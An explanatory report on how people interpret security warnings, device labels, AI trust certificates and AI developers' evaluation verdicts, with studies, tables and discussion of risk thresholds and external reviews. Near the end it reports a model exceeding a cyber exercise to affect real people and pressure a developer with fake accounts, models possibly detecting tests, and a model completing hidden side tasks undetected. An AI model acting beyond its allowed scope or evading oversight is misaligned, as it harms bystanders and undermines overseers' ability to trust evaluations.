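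Warnings about unencrypted pages worked differently. When a black circle appeared beside the words "not private", 48% of people feared theft and 41% malware. With "not secure", 37% feared theft and 51% malware. A missing connection lock should make people think of theft, so "not private" conveyed the threat more accurately. The pattern was weaker with a red triangle. Chrome adopted "not secure", which had performed reasonably well overall and matched the wording "secure". Narrow words may work better in warnings than in reassurances because people look for a reason when they are alarmed but don't need one when they feel reassured.

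These answers may be unreliable because participants were answering questions to unlock free articles on news sites, so many were probably in a hurry. Some may also have chosen "none of the above" because they did not understand the picture. Every version had some text beside the icon, so the test cannot show whether any word was better than a lock alone. In three later surveys at Google, Thompson and colleagues tried 14 variations in how browsers display company names and web addresses, and none significantly changed people's understanding of a login page's security or identity.

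### Labels in two layers

A label can keep a short summary on the package and put the detail behind a link. In *Ask the Experts*, Emami-Naeini, Agarwal and colleagues (2020) designed such a label for internet-connected devices such as cameras and fitness trackers. They first interviewed 22 privacy and security experts about what the label should contain. They then surveyed the experts in two rounds, showing them the arguments for and against each item and asking them to rate whether it belonged on the label, and whether in the summary or behind the link. This procedure, known as the Delphi method, keeps answers anonymous so that participants can change their minds without following the most senior person.

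The experts mostly reserved the first layer, printed on the box or displayed prominently online, for facts that ordinary buyers would understand and care about. The second layer, reached through a web link or QR code, has room for technical facts, some of which the experts wanted mainly so that specialists could hold companies to account.

Fifteen owners of connected devices then looked at a prototype. All of them clearly understood the first layer. Those without technical knowledge found parts of the second layer harder, but everyone still wanted it, partly so they could look up unfamiliar terms online. The results are encouraging for the first layer, although the study did not compare the label with another. The study also tested whether people understood what was on the label, and a buyer could understand every item but still assume that a laboratory had confirmed them, or that a camera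 with such a thorough label must be hard to hack.

Other studies of device labels have mostly measured what buyers want. *Security Update Labels* (2019) describes an earlier label by Emami-Naeini and colleagues, which included ratings that would require outside testing. They interviewed 24 people and surveyed 200, who considered security and privacy important when buying a home camera or a smart thermostat, but not a smart toothbrush. *Caveat (IoT) Emptor* (2023) summarises two later surveys. One asked 1,371 people how items on a label affected their sense of risk and willingness to buy. In the other, 180 people were willing to pay a substantial premium for devices with better practices. Labels like these evidently influence what people say they would buy, so it is more important to find out whether buyers read them correctly.

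Information in a second layer may not reach even the experts who need it. According to *Navigating the Prescription Drug Information System*, the FDA's official drug label has 17 sections, and the effectiveness results are in section 14, apart from the safety data. Doctors have access to all of it, yet many misunderstood what approval requires. A second layer can also reassure people about the wrong thing, as Chrome's panel of connection details may have done for shoppers worried about the plant shop.

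### Why some explanations worked

The evidence on the different formats is uneven.

| Change | Effect on comprehension | Effect on trust or choices |
|---|---|---|
| Stating what the check covered | Explanations in audit reports left the gap open, and words beside the padlock barely helped | Words beside the padlock raised or lowered trust in general |
| Stating what nobody has shown | Improved in the drug experiments, often from a low level | Shifted choices by 12 to 19 points in Schwartz and Woloshin's trial |
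| Grading the evidence | None of these experiments isolated it | None of these experiments isolated it |
| Giving numbers | Improved in the mifepristone trial | People felt better equipped to decide |
| Putting detail in a second layer | Harder to follow for people without technical knowledge | People wanted it anyway |

Drug explanations may have succeeded where audit reports failed because they named one missing fact that mattered to the decision, such as whether a drug prevents heart attacks. The audit text described professional duties in general terms and left readers to work out what could still go wrong with their investment. The difference in tasks could also explain the contrast, since participants in the auditing experiment answered questions about responsibilities, while those in the main drug trial chose a product. But the FDA's comparison of two wordings for the same approval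 is consistent with the first explanation. Both wordings mentioned the missing evidence, and the one that referred to living longer and feeling better was easier to understand.

Sellers have the least reason to print this kind of statement. When the FDA invited comments on its research into accelerated approval, some commenters warned that too much disclosure could put patients off useful drugs, and one proposed removing the part about unknown outcomes. In response, the FDA planned a 400-person experiment in which some versions of the disclosure would omit that part. A frightened patient may indeed refuse a drug that would have helped. But a drop in interest alone would not show that the disclosure had done harm, since some patients would have wanted the drug only because they believed it was known to prolong life.

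## Experiments with labels and certificates for AI systems

Most researchers who have tested labels and certificates for AI systems asked whether people trusted a labelled system more, and usually people did. Far fewer asked what people thought the label covered, so it is hard to say how much of the extra trust came from overreading the label.

Labels and certificates for AI systems are easy to overread. An auditor may check how a company stores its users' data, whether its system treats men and women alike, or how often the system is right, but a good result on one of these is weak evidence of a good result on the others. The company may also change the system a week after the audit.

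### Trust in certified systems

In *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023) studied the Digital Trust Label, which a Swiss foundation had created for digital services in general. To earn it, a service must pass an outside audit against 35 criteria in four groups: security, data protection, reliability and "fair user interaction". The criteria include encrypting data in transit and keeping the service running, but none covers how often an AI's answers are right.

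The 302 people in the survey matched the Swiss population in age and gender. Each picked one high-stakes use of AI (medical diagnosis, hiring or loan approval) and one low-stakes use (music recommendations, route planning or price comparison), and rated both from 0 to 100. They then learned about the label and rated the same two uses again, this time assuming the AI had earned it.

| | Before | With the label | Rise |
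|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, high stakes | 49.4 | 58.5 | 9.1 |
| Willingness to use, high stakes | 52.9 | 61.3 | 8.4 |
| Trust, low stakes | 66.7 | 73.3 | 6.6 |
| Willingness to use, low stakes | 71.5 | 76.1 | 4.6 |

All four rises were statistically significant, but the label may not have caused all of them. No comparison group gave a second rating without the label. Participants had also answered several questions about the label's merits, so they could easily guess which way their ratings were expected to move. The high-stakes ratings started lower, so they had more room to rise.

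It is also unclear what people were trusting the AI to do. Reading about data protection gave people good reason to trust a hospital's AI more if they worried that it would leak their records, but not if they worried about a wrong diagnosis. Yet 71% of participants said they would be more likely to accept an AI's decision or recommendation if the AI had the label. Accepting a diagnosis should depend mainly on whether it is right, so this looks like overreading. Some participants may have reasoned more soundly that a company willing to face an audit is probably careful in other ways too. Only 55% agreed that the label addressed their concerns, so at least 16% said they would be more accepting even though they didn't agree that it did.

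*Beyond Black Boxes* (de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned people to see a label or not. The first two experiments used volunteers recruited through social media, mostly in Germany. Participants imagined applying for a job at a company where an AI system called MyJob would decide whether to invite them to an interview. Some saw a simple "trustworthy AI" label with an explanation, and in the second experiment others saw a version that also listed seven principles proposed by an EU expert group. The third experiment used the longer label with a sample chosen to represent the UK population, and half the participants rated systems that recommended music or television series rather than systems that assessed applications.

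The table shows how much higher the ratings were with a label than without one, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Experiment and label | Trust in its competence | Trust in its goodwill and integrity | Intention to use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (128 people), simple | 0.95 | 0.84 | 1.10 |
| Second (232 people), simple | 2.06 | 1.53 | 2.21 |
| Second, with seven principles | 2.63 | 1.97 | 2.46 |
| Third (846 people), with seven principles | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.64 |

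The simple label had about twice the effect in the second experiment as in the first, although the task was the same and the volunteers were similar. The third experiment gives the best estimate of the effect's size because its sample was much larger and more representative. It found no significant difference between high and low stakes, unlike the pattern in the Swiss survey.

Participants in the third experiment read that a labelled system "meets established criteria to be considered trustworthy" and that a panel of experts had verified this. When they rated it as more trustworthy, they were mostly believing what the researchers had told them. A general claim of trustworthiness is hard to overread because it already covers nearly everything, and the greater danger is that no audit could support it.

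The label raised trust in the system's goodwill by nearly a point. One of the statements people rated was that MyJob "cares about my well-being". An expert panel could confirm that a program handles applications properly, but hardly that it cares about the applicants, so a halo effect could explain the increase. However, the same scale included statements about integrity, which an audit might bear on, and de Almeida and colleagues reported only the average.

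Adding the seven principles to the label raised trust in the system's competence by a further 0.55 points. De Almeida and colleagues argued from this that AI labels should carry comprehensive information. But all the added information was favourable. In the drug experiments, adding a statement of what nobody had yet shown improved comprehension. A similar statement on an AI label might well lower trust.

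Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues (2024) found in *In seal we trust?*, a preregistered online study, that trust seals for AI systems generally made no difference to trust. Trust did rise among participants who trusted the institution issuing the seal. These participants may be more trusting in general, which could explain part of the link, but the link also fits the finding by Lins and colleagues that a seal from an issuer without credibility made people sceptical.

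These results may also differ from those in the MyJob experiments because of who issued the label. The MyJob participants read that it came from a specialist foundation and a panel of experts, so they had little reason to doubt it. In an app store or on a company's website, people would often see an AI seal without such an introduction.

### Grades instead of a pass mark

A pass-or-fail certificate cannot show how well a system did. Pfeuffer tested an alternative, a horizontal traffic light with a red, yellow or green circle filled in, on fictional smart fridges and voice assistants.

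In *Instilling (Dis-)Trust in AI Products* (Pfeuffer, 2025), traffic-light colours showed how well a product protected data. The 102 participants rated each product first without a label, then with traffic lights and with text labels that gave the same information. In *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products* (Pfeuffer, 2026), 100 German speakers saw the same traffic light but were told that it stood for overall trustworthiness, judged by the EU expert group's seven criteria. This time the products had pictures, invented brands and, in some cases, advertising slogans.

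In both experiments, the better a product's grade, the more people trusted it and the more they would pay for it. They reacted in much the same way to the light in one experiment, which covered data protection alone, and to the identical light in the other, which covered seven properties. They may have responded to the colour and ignored the scope. But the comparison was not randomised, and the experiments had different participants, pictures and trust questions, so they cannot show whether the broader light raised trust more.

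More trust was also reasonable in both cases. A smart fridge may hold its owner's card details, so good data protection is a reason to trust it. To test for overreading, a researcher could tell each person, at random, that the same green light stood for either data protection or overall trustworthiness, then ask whether the fridge would order the right groceries. People who thought the data protection light made correct orders more likely would probably be overreading it.

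The overall grade also doesn't show, even to a careful reader, how a product did on any one property. A green product might have excellent privacy and mediocre reliability, or the reverse. Pfeuffer deliberately did not tell participants where the boundaries between the colours lay or how the seven criteria combined into one colour, because Pfeuffer thinks there is no adequate objective method yet.

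Each participant also saw all three colours, one after another, with a description of what they meant, so they could rate green above red mostly by following the instructions. Shoppers would often see only one grade and no explanation, so the effect would probably be smaller.

The second experiment included something close to a test for a halo effect. After rating the products, people rated the brands, and a brand whose product had a green light scored no better than one whose product had a red light. This is only weak evidence against a halo effect, because participants had seen each of the 16 invented brand names only once and had probably forgotten which colour went with which brand.

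People who rated their own knowledge of AI more highly reacted more strongly to the labels, trusting green products more and red ones less. Pfeuffer suggested that people may need some knowledge of AI to benefit from such labels, but warned that the pattern might arise partly because some ratings were already near the bottom of the scale. The people who felt most knowledgeable may also have put more faith in a vague label, since nobody in the experiment could know what separated green from yellow. Similarly, in Amtivo's survey, the people most confident of spotting fake marks were the most likely to claim familiarity with invented ones.

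### What people assume about an unlabelled system

In both of Pfeuffer's experiments, people rated products without a label about the same as products with a yellow light. Pfeuffer called this a bias and argued that it strongly supports making graded labels compulsory. But if unlabelled products are about average, a middle rating is a sensible guess for someone who knows nothing about a product.

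Under a voluntary scheme, companies would display a green light and hide a red one, so a missing label would be bad news, and it would be a mistake to guess otherwise. People might also assume that somebody has already checked the product. According to research cited by Pfeuffer, people often presume that AI products, for example in healthcare and hiring, have safeguards like those in the EU criteria.

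Seeing a label on one system can change how people judge another. In the third MyJob experiment, each participant rated two AI systems. One group saw a label on one of the two, and the other group saw no labels. Every unlabeled system carried a note that it had "not received a certification label".

| Second system, unlabelled for everyone | The other system had a label | Neither system had a label |
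|---|---|---|
| Trust in its competence | 3.92 | 4.21 |
| Trust in its goodwill and integrity | 3.53 | 3.66 |
| Intention to use it | 3.03 | 3.32 |

The differences in trust in the system's competence and in intention to use it were statistically significant. The loss of trust in the unlabelled system's competence was a little over a third as large as the gain for the labelled one. Warnings on false headlines had the opposite effect on unmarked headlines, making them more believable.

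Whether this loss was justified depends on why the system had no label. A missing certificate is a fair warning if most good systems have been certified, but it means little if few developers have applied. The note left out whether the system had failed an audit or never had one. Pfeuffer also thinks pass-or-fail labels leave this distinction unclear. A small developer that could not afford an audit might lose users to a competitor whose system was no better. De Almeida and colleagues warned that slow or biased certification would make this worse.

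### When a certified system performs badly

People can correct some mistaken assumptions by using a system. In an online experiment, 644 participants used an AI that identified bacterial infestations. The AI was either reliable or unreliable, and some participants read that it was certified. *Certified But Imperfect*, the consulting firm OwnYourAI's summary of the research, reports that before using the AI, participants who had read that it was certified trusted it more (an average rating of 3.53, compared with 3.19) and were slightly less vigilant (3.67, compared with 3.87).

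Once people had used the AI, the certificate no longer had a direct effect on trust or vigilance, and the system's reliability mattered most. But an unreliable system disappointed people more if it was certified, and people who were more disappointed trusted the system less. The evidence for this indirect effect is weaker than a simple difference between randomly assigned groups would be, because people who were more disappointed may have differed in other ways.

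Participants who are disappointed by a certified AI system's wrong answers have overread the certificate if it covered only data protection. If it covered accuracy, they were right to expect accurate answers, and the issuer or the developer let them down. An experimenter could separate the two cases by telling some participants that the auditor had tested accuracy and others that it had not.

The certificate also made people more likely to follow correct advice from an unreliable system. This is useful because people who have seen an AI make mistakes may dismiss it even when it is right. But if the certificate only made people more willing to follow any advice, they would have followed more wrong advice too. To tell whether it helped, we need to know how often people followed wrong advice as well as correct advice.

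Experience also cannot correct beliefs about things users never see. Someone may soon discover that an AI misidentifies bacteria, but she could use it for years without learning what the company does with her data.

### Accuracy scores as a partial signal

The best evidence that people can use an incomplete signal well comes from an experiment in *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026). Each of 330 people made 30 decisions: ten about whether a skin image showed cancer, ten about whether to approve a loan, and ten about whether a hotel review was genuine. They could make each decision themselves or hand it to one of ten simulated AI systems, and each correct answer earned them 30 coins, worth about ten US cents.

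Earlier studies suggested that people working alone would be right about 55% of the time. The researchers set the good AI systems to be right 90% of the time and the poor ones 15%. Good systems always had a high accuracy score of around 90%. Two-thirds of the poor ones scored around 65%, but the rest scored as high as the good systems. These high-scoring poor systems represented AI that does well in a test but fails on real cases because of flaws in its training data. A low score therefore always meant a poor system, but a high score could belong to either kind. Real developers can be tempted to advertise flattering test results and keep quiet about weaknesses.

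Some participants saw only the systems' names, while others also saw their accuracy scores. The researchers also varied how many of the ten systems were poor, which determined how informative a high score was, as in Edelman's formula.

| Poor systems out of ten | Poor systems among those with high scores | How often a randomly chosen high scorer would be right | Extra correct answers per ten decisions when people saw scores |
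|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 of 8 | 81% | 1.2 |
| 6 | 2 of 6 | 65% | 0.8 |
| 9 | 3 of 4 | 34% | 0.3 (not significant) |

The second and third columns follow from the design, and the last converts the difference in coins earned into correct answers.

People who saw only the systems' names chose poor ones about as often as if they had picked at random. Seeing the scores cut the odds of choosing a poor system by about 91% when three of the ten were poor, 60% when six were, and 55% when nine were. People used the scores mainly to rule out the worst systems, a purpose they suited. Showing the scores offset almost all the harm from doubling the number of poor systems from three to six.

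The scores did not improve decisions about whether to use AI. With six poor systems, choosing by name alone would give a correct answer only 45% of the time, worse than deciding without AI, while choosing a high scorer would give one 65% of the time. People who saw scores should therefore have delegated more often than those who did not, but the two groups delegated about equally often. With nine poor systems, even a high scorer was usually wrong. Nearly everyone would have done better alone, but participants still delegated about a third of their decisions.

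In that last case, people who relied on a high-scoring system may have overread its score by assuming that a system that did well on a test would also do well on the cases in front of them. But people who saw only names also delegated too much, so the scores did not create the problem.

Erlei and colleagues are inconsistent about whether participants who saw scores also knew how many systems were poor. They assume so in their theoretical model, but in describing the experiment they write that nobody was told. The number matters because a high score is a very good sign when three systems are poor and a bad sign when nine are. Participants overestimated the number of poor systems when there were few and underestimated it when there were many.

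Thirty of the 330 participants faced nine poor systems and one good one, but could see each system's data quality as well as its accuracy. They could therefore identify the good system every time, and they got about three more answers right in every ten than people who saw only names. Even so, they delegated only 57.7% of their decisions and, on average, got about five fewer answers right over the whole experiment than they could have. Like the people who underestimated encryption, they relied too little on a trustworthy signal. The researchers suggested overconfidence, a wish to stay in control and lingering distrust as possible reasons.

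Participants in the experiment probably did better than people would in everyday life. A tutorial explained accuracy and data quality, and only those who answered every question about it correctly could continue. Participants also received immediate feedback on whether each answer was right. Somebody who sees "90% accurate" in an advertisement gets neither the tutorial nor the feedback.

### What people think AI labels cover

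Before their survey, Scharowski and colleagues interviewed 12 people for 60 to 90 minutes each. These interviews were the nearest thing to a comprehension test of an AI label. For each of the label's four groups of criteria, the researchers compared what participants expected from its name with what it covered.

The official definition of security matched what 11 of the 12 participants expected. The definition of data protection matched for nine, reliability for eight, and "fair user interaction" for only two. Under the label's criteria, fair user interaction includes treating all users equally and not using their data to charge some of them more. One participant objected that fairness is too subjective to measure. People who see only the name have to rely on their own idea of fairness, and may assume the system was tested for something it wasn't.

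The study had only 12 participants, ten of them women, so these counts are a rough guide at best. The comparison also did not test whether people read extra properties into the label as a whole. Some participants did notice the most important omission on their own, and warned that a label without accuracy figures could lead to "blind trust". But they were discussing the label with an interviewer, whereas a customer choosing an app might look at it for only a few seconds.

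In a study of seals, Wischnewski and colleagues found that participants understood verification seals least, yet most wanted verification for AI systems. In software engineering, verification usually means checking that a program meets its specification. Someone unfamiliar with that meaning could easily think "verified" means that an expert found the system good. If so, the kind of seal participants most wanted could also be the easiest to overread.

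Experts and lay people also seem to judge certificates differently. Abdelwahab Gaballah and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 AI experts and 15 lay users about certification. According to OwnYourAI's *Certified AI System = Trustworthy?*, a summary of the study, lay users were more positive and treated a certificate as a clear sign that they could trust a system. Experts were more sceptical and wanted to know how rigorous the certification process was.

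Both groups preferred an independent certifier and wanted checks to continue after certification. Lay users favoured annual checks, while experts wanted a new check whenever the system changed. The experts' answer fits AI systems better, because developers can update them many times a year. A person who thinks of certification as a yearly inspection could see a valid certificate and assume it covers a version released last week. Users of the fake puzzle games in Apple's store made a similar mistake when they relied on a review of an earlier version.

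In medicine, the experts also thought a certifier should test how well doctors perform with the AI's help, not just the AI alone. A system could be very accurate by itself and still do harm if doctors accepted its occasional errors without question. A hospital that treated a certificate for the AI alone as evidence about its doctors' diagnoses would be reading too much into it.

No published study appears to have tested how lay readers or government officials interpret the evaluation results that AI developers report. The experiment by Erlei and colleagues comes closest, because its accuracy scores were true but incomplete test results. But it measured how trained participants used simple percentages, and many evaluation results are harder to interpret. For example, if a developer reports that a model failed to complete a set of hacking tasks, an official might correctly conclude that this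 version failed those tasks under those conditions, or might wrongly conclude that the model cannot help hackers at all.

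## How AI evaluation results and AI safety marks are worded today

AI developers publish far more about the scope of their results than most seal issuers do, but in documents that few people finish. In November 2026, Anthropic judged that its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not crossed the higher of the company's two risk thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A risk threshold is a level of dangerous capability at which a developer says it will add safeguards. The reasoning behind such a verdict appears in a system card, the document in which a developer reports its tests of a model at release. The card for the previous version, Mythos 5.1, is more than 200 pages long. Most people will see only the verdict, so they get an assurance signal without the explanation of its scope.

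### What "not crossed" means for Mythos 5.2

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 defines both thresholds. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use known weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. The higher one, CB-2, concerns new weapons. A model reaches it if it could replace the few world-leading specialists a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit.

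"Not crossed" therefore means Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 could not yet replace those specialists. A model that falls short of the world's best specialists can still be very useful to someone planning an attack.

The evidence was mixed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the new card's account of an exercise in which teams spent up to 16 hours working with the model on a scenario about either bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) or rare earths. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. Most participants said they could not have finished in time without it. But no report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model cited barely relevant papers and overrated the novelty of small changes to existing work. Teams also had practical problems that Anthropic attributed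 to its software and tools, not necessarily to the model. If so, the scores may understate what the model could do in a better set-up.

Mowshowitz, a commentator who reviews these cards, agreed with the verdict but asked what score would have changed it. The question is fair because Anthropic weighs many results together and then decides, whereas a certificate authority checks control of a domain by a rule written in advance. He also doubted that Anthropic's method would catch a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

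The September card for Mythos 5.1 shows how much judgement is involved. In a similar exercise, teams of general biologists competed with teams that included plant disease specialists. Graders could not reliably tell the two groups' work apart, and Anthropic agreed with the organisers that the generalists had largely overcome their lack of expertise in that scenario. Anthropic still judged that the model fell short of CB-2, citing weak original ideas, poor strategic judgement and errors that only an expert would catch. So few chemists rated the model's help that replacing one could have changed the overall result. Two considered it comparable to a knowledgeable expert, and a third gave it zero out of four.

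Even a careful reader of the card could be wrong about which version of the model was tested. The card states that Anthropic ran all the tests in that part on the final snapshot of Mythos 5.1. Two pages later, it explains that several scores came from an earlier snapshot without the training that makes the model refuse harmful requests. Participants in the expert exercises generally used that snapshot too. This was a sensible choice, because refusals would have hidden what the model could do.

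The strength of the wording also varies within the card. The summary states that Mythos 5.1 has CB-1 capabilities, but the body says that it is hard to be sure and that, as a precaution, Anthropic treats the model as having them. For CB-2, the summary mentions "some uncertainty", while the body states without qualification that the model does not cross the threshold.

Several broader readings of the November verdict go beyond its scope:

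- *Mythos 5.2 cannot help anyone make a biological weapon.* Anthropic already treated Mythos 5.1 as able to help people with basic training make known weapons. On two long virology tasks that version scored 0.81 and 0.87, above the 0.80 that Anthropic considers notable.
- *Fable 5.2 is safe to offer to the public because Mythos 5.2 is below the threshold.* Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes them as the same underlying model, with stronger safeguards on Fable. A test of what the model can do is no evidence of how well those safeguards work.
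- *Nobody has tried to use Claude for this.* CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reports that the company blocked scientists who had used its models in ways that could support weapons development.
- *Outside experts reached the verdict.* Outside experts took part in Anthropic's testing, but Anthropic made the decision.
- *The model is below the threshold for every danger.* Each threshold has its own tests. On a test of running influence campaigns, for example, a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored in the range associated with one of Anthropic's thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result "inconclusive", partly because the targets were simulated people.
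- *The next version will be below it too.* Mythos 5.2 came out ten weeks after Mythos 5.1.

People can also take such results as worse news than they are. The experts tested an unprotected model, and Fable's safeguards should make it less useful to an attacker than that model, unless the attacker gets around them.

### "High" at OpenAI, an alert at Google

Verdicts from different companies are often less comparable than they look. In its August 2025 system card for GPT-5, OpenAI classed the model as "High" capability in biology and chemistry as a precaution, although it did "not have definitive evidence" that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. That month, Google reported in its model card for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think that the model had reached an early-warning alert for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, but did not conclude that it had reached the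 critical level.

Both models are now old, but their cards show how easily someone could misjudge one company's model by another's vocabulary. A reader who compared "High" for GPT-5 with "not crossed" for Mythos 5.2 could wrongly conclude that GPT-5, the older model, was more dangerous, because "High" sounds worse. OpenAI's "High" covers help for novices with known threats, so it roughly corresponds to Anthropic's lower threshold. CB-2 corresponds to OpenAI's "Critical".

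The three companies also express doubt differently. OpenAI assigned the higher class and added that it lacked proof. Google had a separate alert that comes before the critical level. When Anthropic is unsure whether a model has passed CB-1, it treats the model as if it has. For CB-2, however, it declared Mythos 5.1 below the threshold while keeping extra safeguards.

### What "external testing" consisted of

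The summary of the Mythos 5.1 card also rates the risk from automated AI research as low, and adds that testing by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, "produced findings consistent with this assessment". Readers could easily take this to mean that METR had independently repeated the company's work.

METR (2026) describes a more modest review, which relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one staff member. METR had ten business days to run a small number of its own tests, and Anthropic could review and edit its summary. For the earlier Mythos 5, METR (2026) had used 38 of its hardest software tasks and found that the tasks could not set an upper limit on the model's abilities. Results can be consistent with a claim just because the test was too easy to contradict it.

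METR later had much more access, and its conclusions became harder to summarise in one word. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. According to Mowshowitz, METR estimated that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. One of Anthropic's two stated reasons for judging Mythos 5.1 to be below the threshold was that the company had not seen AI produce a sustained doubling of its pace.

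Four days after METR published, Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 and again judged that the threshold did not apply. Mowshowitz objected strongly. Outsiders cannot easily settle the dispute because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster.

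Thresholds can also change between verdicts. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists updates to the thresholds for automated research and novel weapons. Two verdicts of "not crossed" from different months may therefore refer to different thresholds.

### The reason behind "low risk"

Evaluators may call a model's risk "low" because the model is too weak to do much harm, because it has no inclination to do harm, or because safeguards would stop it. The reason determines how long the verdict is likely to last, but the word "low" doesn't show which reason applies. A verdict based on weakness stops holding as models improve, and one based on safeguards holds only while they are switched on.

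METR reviewed another part of the August report, on misalignment, which is when a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic had argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

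METR was also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made METR think the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose. A reader who saw only that METR agreed the risk was low could therefore take this as support for safeguards that METR had found reasons to doubt.

Jurkovic and colleagues described their review as relatively lightweight and based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part, though it made no redactions and the reviewers did not change any conclusions. The reviewers' agreement has some value because METR was plainly willing to criticise, but they reached it without an inspection.

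If METR was right about the reason, the verdict becomes less reliable as models become more capable. In the September card, Anthropic already described Mythos 5.1 as one of the most capable models it had tested at completing hidden side tasks without detection. Anthropic considered this and kept the rating at "low".

That rating was less favourable than before. In June, the summary of the Mythos 5 card mistakenly described the risk as "low", and Anthropic (2026) corrected it to "very low" about two weeks later. The August report raised the risk rating from "very low" to "low" because incidents during cybersecurity tests had made the company less certain, and the September card repeated that rating. Someone who read only the uncorrected June summary and the September summary would have seen "low" both times and missed the change.

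Safeguards can fail without outsiders noticing. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026) describes how Anthropic found that its filters for biological weapons had been off for 11 months in its work with contractors, covering 133 million exchanges. The company then downgraded its February verdict. The earlier statement had been wrong about the safeguards in place, so it would have misled even a reader who understood its scope. TRUSTe's missed reviews created the same kind of false signal, but Anthropic disclosed the fault itself.

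METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* also concluded that the February report did not adequately support its claim that catastrophic risk from automated research was very low. This criticism of the argument does not show that the risk was high.

### How the UK institute states its limits

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has been unusually direct about what its tests leave out. When it set out its approach in 2024, then called the AI Safety Institute, it said that its evaluations were not comprehensive and that it did not aim to declare any system safe. In a joint report on OpenAI's o1 model that December, it and its American counterpart called their findings preliminary because their time and resources had been limited. Readers can learn from these statements which conclusion not to draw, as they could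 from the better drug disclosures.

The wording of evaluation results and safety marks cannot prevent every misreading. In August 2026 the UK AISI reported on a hacking exercise in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes how the model used fake accounts to pressure a real developer into approving malicious code.

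Nine out of 43 is about 21%, but that isn't an estimate of how often ordinary conversations with Claude would go like this. The institute had given the model a hacking task and deliberately left its internet access on, and the model ran without the cyber safeguards that protect the public version. The result is still serious because it shows what the model could do under those conditions.

Newer models behaved better in later tests, and the institute and Anthropic disagree about whether this was because training had improved them or because they had detected the tests. In the second case, a good result would cover only how the model behaves when it detects a test, and a date or version number on the result would not reveal this limit. PIP had a similar advantage when TÜV announced its visits.

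### What happens when others repeat the result

Qualifications can quickly disappear when evaluation results are summarized. In the Mythos 5 card, Anthropic judged that the model fell short of CB-2 but called this verdict "much less clear" than earlier ones. *Behold Mythos!*, from a newsletter by the education company DeepLearning.AI, omitted that qualification and reported that Anthropic believed the model could not substitute for human expertise in pursuits such as developing chemical or biological weapons.

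The new sentence omitted the doubt. It also left out that the threshold concerned novel weapons and the scarcest specialists, so the claim seemed to cover known weapons and ordinary expertise too. The next sentence partly corrected this by adding that Anthropic found it hard to say whether people with undergraduate-level knowledge could use the model for such purposes. A reader who quoted only the first sentence would attribute to Anthropic a claim it had not made.

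The same article reported that Anthropic rated the models' propensity to act against users' intentions as "very low". The rating was for the risk of catastrophic harm, so it could be accurate even for a model that often ignored its user in small ways.

Even a well-informed writer can distort a finding by shortening it. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) covers the October review under the heading "METR Questions Risk Report Methodology But Affirms Risk is Low". The heading keeps both the criticism and the agreement, but "affirms" sounds more certain than a best guess, and the heading omits METR's reason.

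Developers can also word their own results in ways that invite overreading. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the post that launched those models in June, described Fable 5 as a model the company had "made safe for general use". It then explained that the safeguards redirect questions on some topics to a weaker model. Anthropic's later card for Mythos 5.1 described catastrophic risk from known chemical and biological weapons, with safeguards in place, as "low, but still not negligible". Both descriptions may be defensible, since people also call cars safe for general use, but a reader would learn only from the later one that some risk remained.

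### The CE mark on AI systems

The EU's AI Act extends the CE mark to AI systems it classes as high-risk, such as software that ranks job applicants or decides who can borrow money. Software can carry the mark digitally. The provider must meet requirements on risk management, data, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity, among others, to apply the mark.

For most of the stand-alone uses listed in the EU AI Act, including hiring and lending, providers assess their own systems, as manufacturers do with household appliances. Some biometric systems need assessment by a notified body. The CE mark therefore does not show that an outside laboratory has tested hiring software for bias. The Act also requires an appropriate level of accuracy, not a particular score.

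The CE mark applies to a system with an intended purpose. The EU AI Act sets separate rules for general-purpose models such as Claude, which do not receive a CE mark in their own right. If a firm builds a hiring tool on one of these models, the tool's mark covers its use in hiring and is not evidence about how well the model answers medical questions. A substantial change to the tool requires a new assessment.

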